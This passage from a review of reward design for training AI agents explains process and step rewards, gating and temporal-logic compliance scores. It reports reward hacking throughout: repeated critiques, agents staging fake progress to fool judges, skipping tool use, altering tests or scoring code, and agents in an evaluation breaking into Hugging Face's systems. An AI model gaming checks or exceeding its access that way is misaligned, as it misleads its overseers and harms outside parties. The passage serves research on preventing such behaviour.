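The same problem appears when the task is to criticise other answers. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for matching human critiques. When the reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, it wrote far too many critiques. When the reward also measured precision, the model eventually repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the scorer to check for repetition.

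### Rewards for an agent's turns

A tool-using agent can earn step rewards through its actions as well as its words. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a web agent that earns a reward for each step and keeps filling in form fields without ever submitting the form. One remedy is to make the step reward depend on the final result. *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives a search agent a bonus for each tool call equal to 0.5 per cent of its accuracy reward, up to 15 per cent at 30 calls, so an agent whose answer earns no accuracy reward gets no bonus.

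Such a gate brings back the sparse-reward problem. *What Broke & Why* warns that if every early attempt fails, a strict gate removes all the intermediate rewards just when the agent most needs them. It recommends keeping rewards for structure and safety active throughout, and applying the gate to efficiency rewards once the agent sometimes succeeds. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) instead gives failed attempts a limited amount of credit for finding new information, and penalises redundant calls even when the answer is right. A language model decides which calls are redundant, so this reward depends on that model's judgement.

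Other methods enforce the order of calls. The reward in *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* gives a call no credit for its place in the workflow if any prerequisite is missing or out of order. This rule serves the same purpose as the stages of a reward machine.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives each stage a formal condition in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. The agent first writes a plan for a programming task. A language model turns the plan into stages with conditions and assigns each of the agent's actions to a stage. Programs check the conditions they can decide, and a language model judges the rest.

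Wang and colleagues expect the agent to try to fool this judge with "ritualistic behaviors", such as rerunning the same test to look as if it is repeatedly fixing a fault, so they limit the stage rewards. A successful attempt earns 1 and a failed one earns $-1$. Meeting a stage's condition adds 0.5 in a successful attempt and 0.2 in a failed one, and missing it subtracts the same amount. Before any penalties for individual tool calls, every step of a successful attempt therefore earns at least 0.5, and every step of a failed one earns at most $-0.8$.

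This limit has less effect when all the attempts at a task fail, which is one of the cases where Wang and colleagues use stage rewards. The outcomes are then identical, and the training method divides the remaining differences by their spread, so apart from the tool-call penalties, a weight of 0.2 has the same effect as a weight of 1. The penalties don't fully close the gap between accepted and rejected stages. A penalised action earns $-1$ if the judge accepts its stage, while an action in a rejected stage earns $-1.2$.

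The larger of the two trained models solved 77.3 per cent of the tasks in TerminalBench-2.1, a test of command-line work. Across three benchmarks, the trained models beat their starting models by an average of 9.89 per cent. That gain includes the effect of the outcome reward, so it does not measure what the stage rewards contributed.

Elkoussy and Perez write rules for agents in an extended form of linear temporal logic (LTL). For example, $G(\text{search} \rightarrow F\,\text{cite})$ requires the agent to cite something after every search. An agent that never searches also satisfies this rule, so the designer needs another rule that requires a search. The compliance score is the total weight of the rules the agent satisfies, divided by the total weight of all the rules.

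This weighted share is easier to learn from than a yes-or-no verdict, but it differs from robustness, which turns negative if even one rule is broken. The medical agent could skip its required check and still score 0.9 if that rule carried a tenth of the weight. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the logic does not determine the weights. They gave about 73 per cent of the weight to rules about the order and number of calls, partly so that a single arithmetic error would not ruin the score.

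They trained a small model on 300 short tasks. Half of the reward was for compliance, and the rest was for the right answer and similarity to a reference run. On patterns the model had not seen, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5. The tools had generic names and did simple integer arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence about agents in less orderly settings. The rules can also block a forbidden call before it happens. Blocking with a warning improved compliance for five of seven models without any training.

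*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) points out that checking the state of a database or file system after each call can't show whether reading and exploring were useful, because they leave the state unchanged. Among the common benchmarks it examined, the highest coverage was only about 0.4. Recording the calls themselves, as Elkoussy and Perez do, shows that the agent read a file but not that it used what it read. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes agents that call a search tool as required and then answer from memory. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this kind of behaviour "tool-call hacking".

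Researchers have rarely isolated the effect of the reward's form. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) criticizes the search-agent methods it reviews for this. One used only a sparse reward, another only a dense one, and a third compared rewards in a single training run.

### Exploiting the final scorer

Some of the best-known cases involve the final test, so they are not evidence against step rewards. The survey describes coding agents that write the expected outputs into their programs, copy a reference solution or exploit weaknesses in the test environment. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that recent models had altered tests or scoring code during long programming and research tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites METR's findings on OpenAI's o3 as one reason for building a test of such behaviour.

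In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently looking for information about the evaluation. Neither this case nor the earlier METR report shows that step rewards caused the behaviour, because many parts of a model's training could have contributed to what it does in an evaluation.

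Rewarding an exploit in one task may also affect a model's behaviour in other tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cites a 2025 experiment in which training on low-stakes reward hacks led to new kinds of reward hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour.

Final scorers can also fail during ordinary mathematics training. In one run by Cheng and colleagues that doubled the process rewards, the answer checker began to accept long, highly repetitive responses because they contained the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried giving these responses no reward, but the model produced forms of repetition that their detector missed. Making step rewards depend on the final result would not help here, because a response that passes the faulty check would also receive the step rewards.
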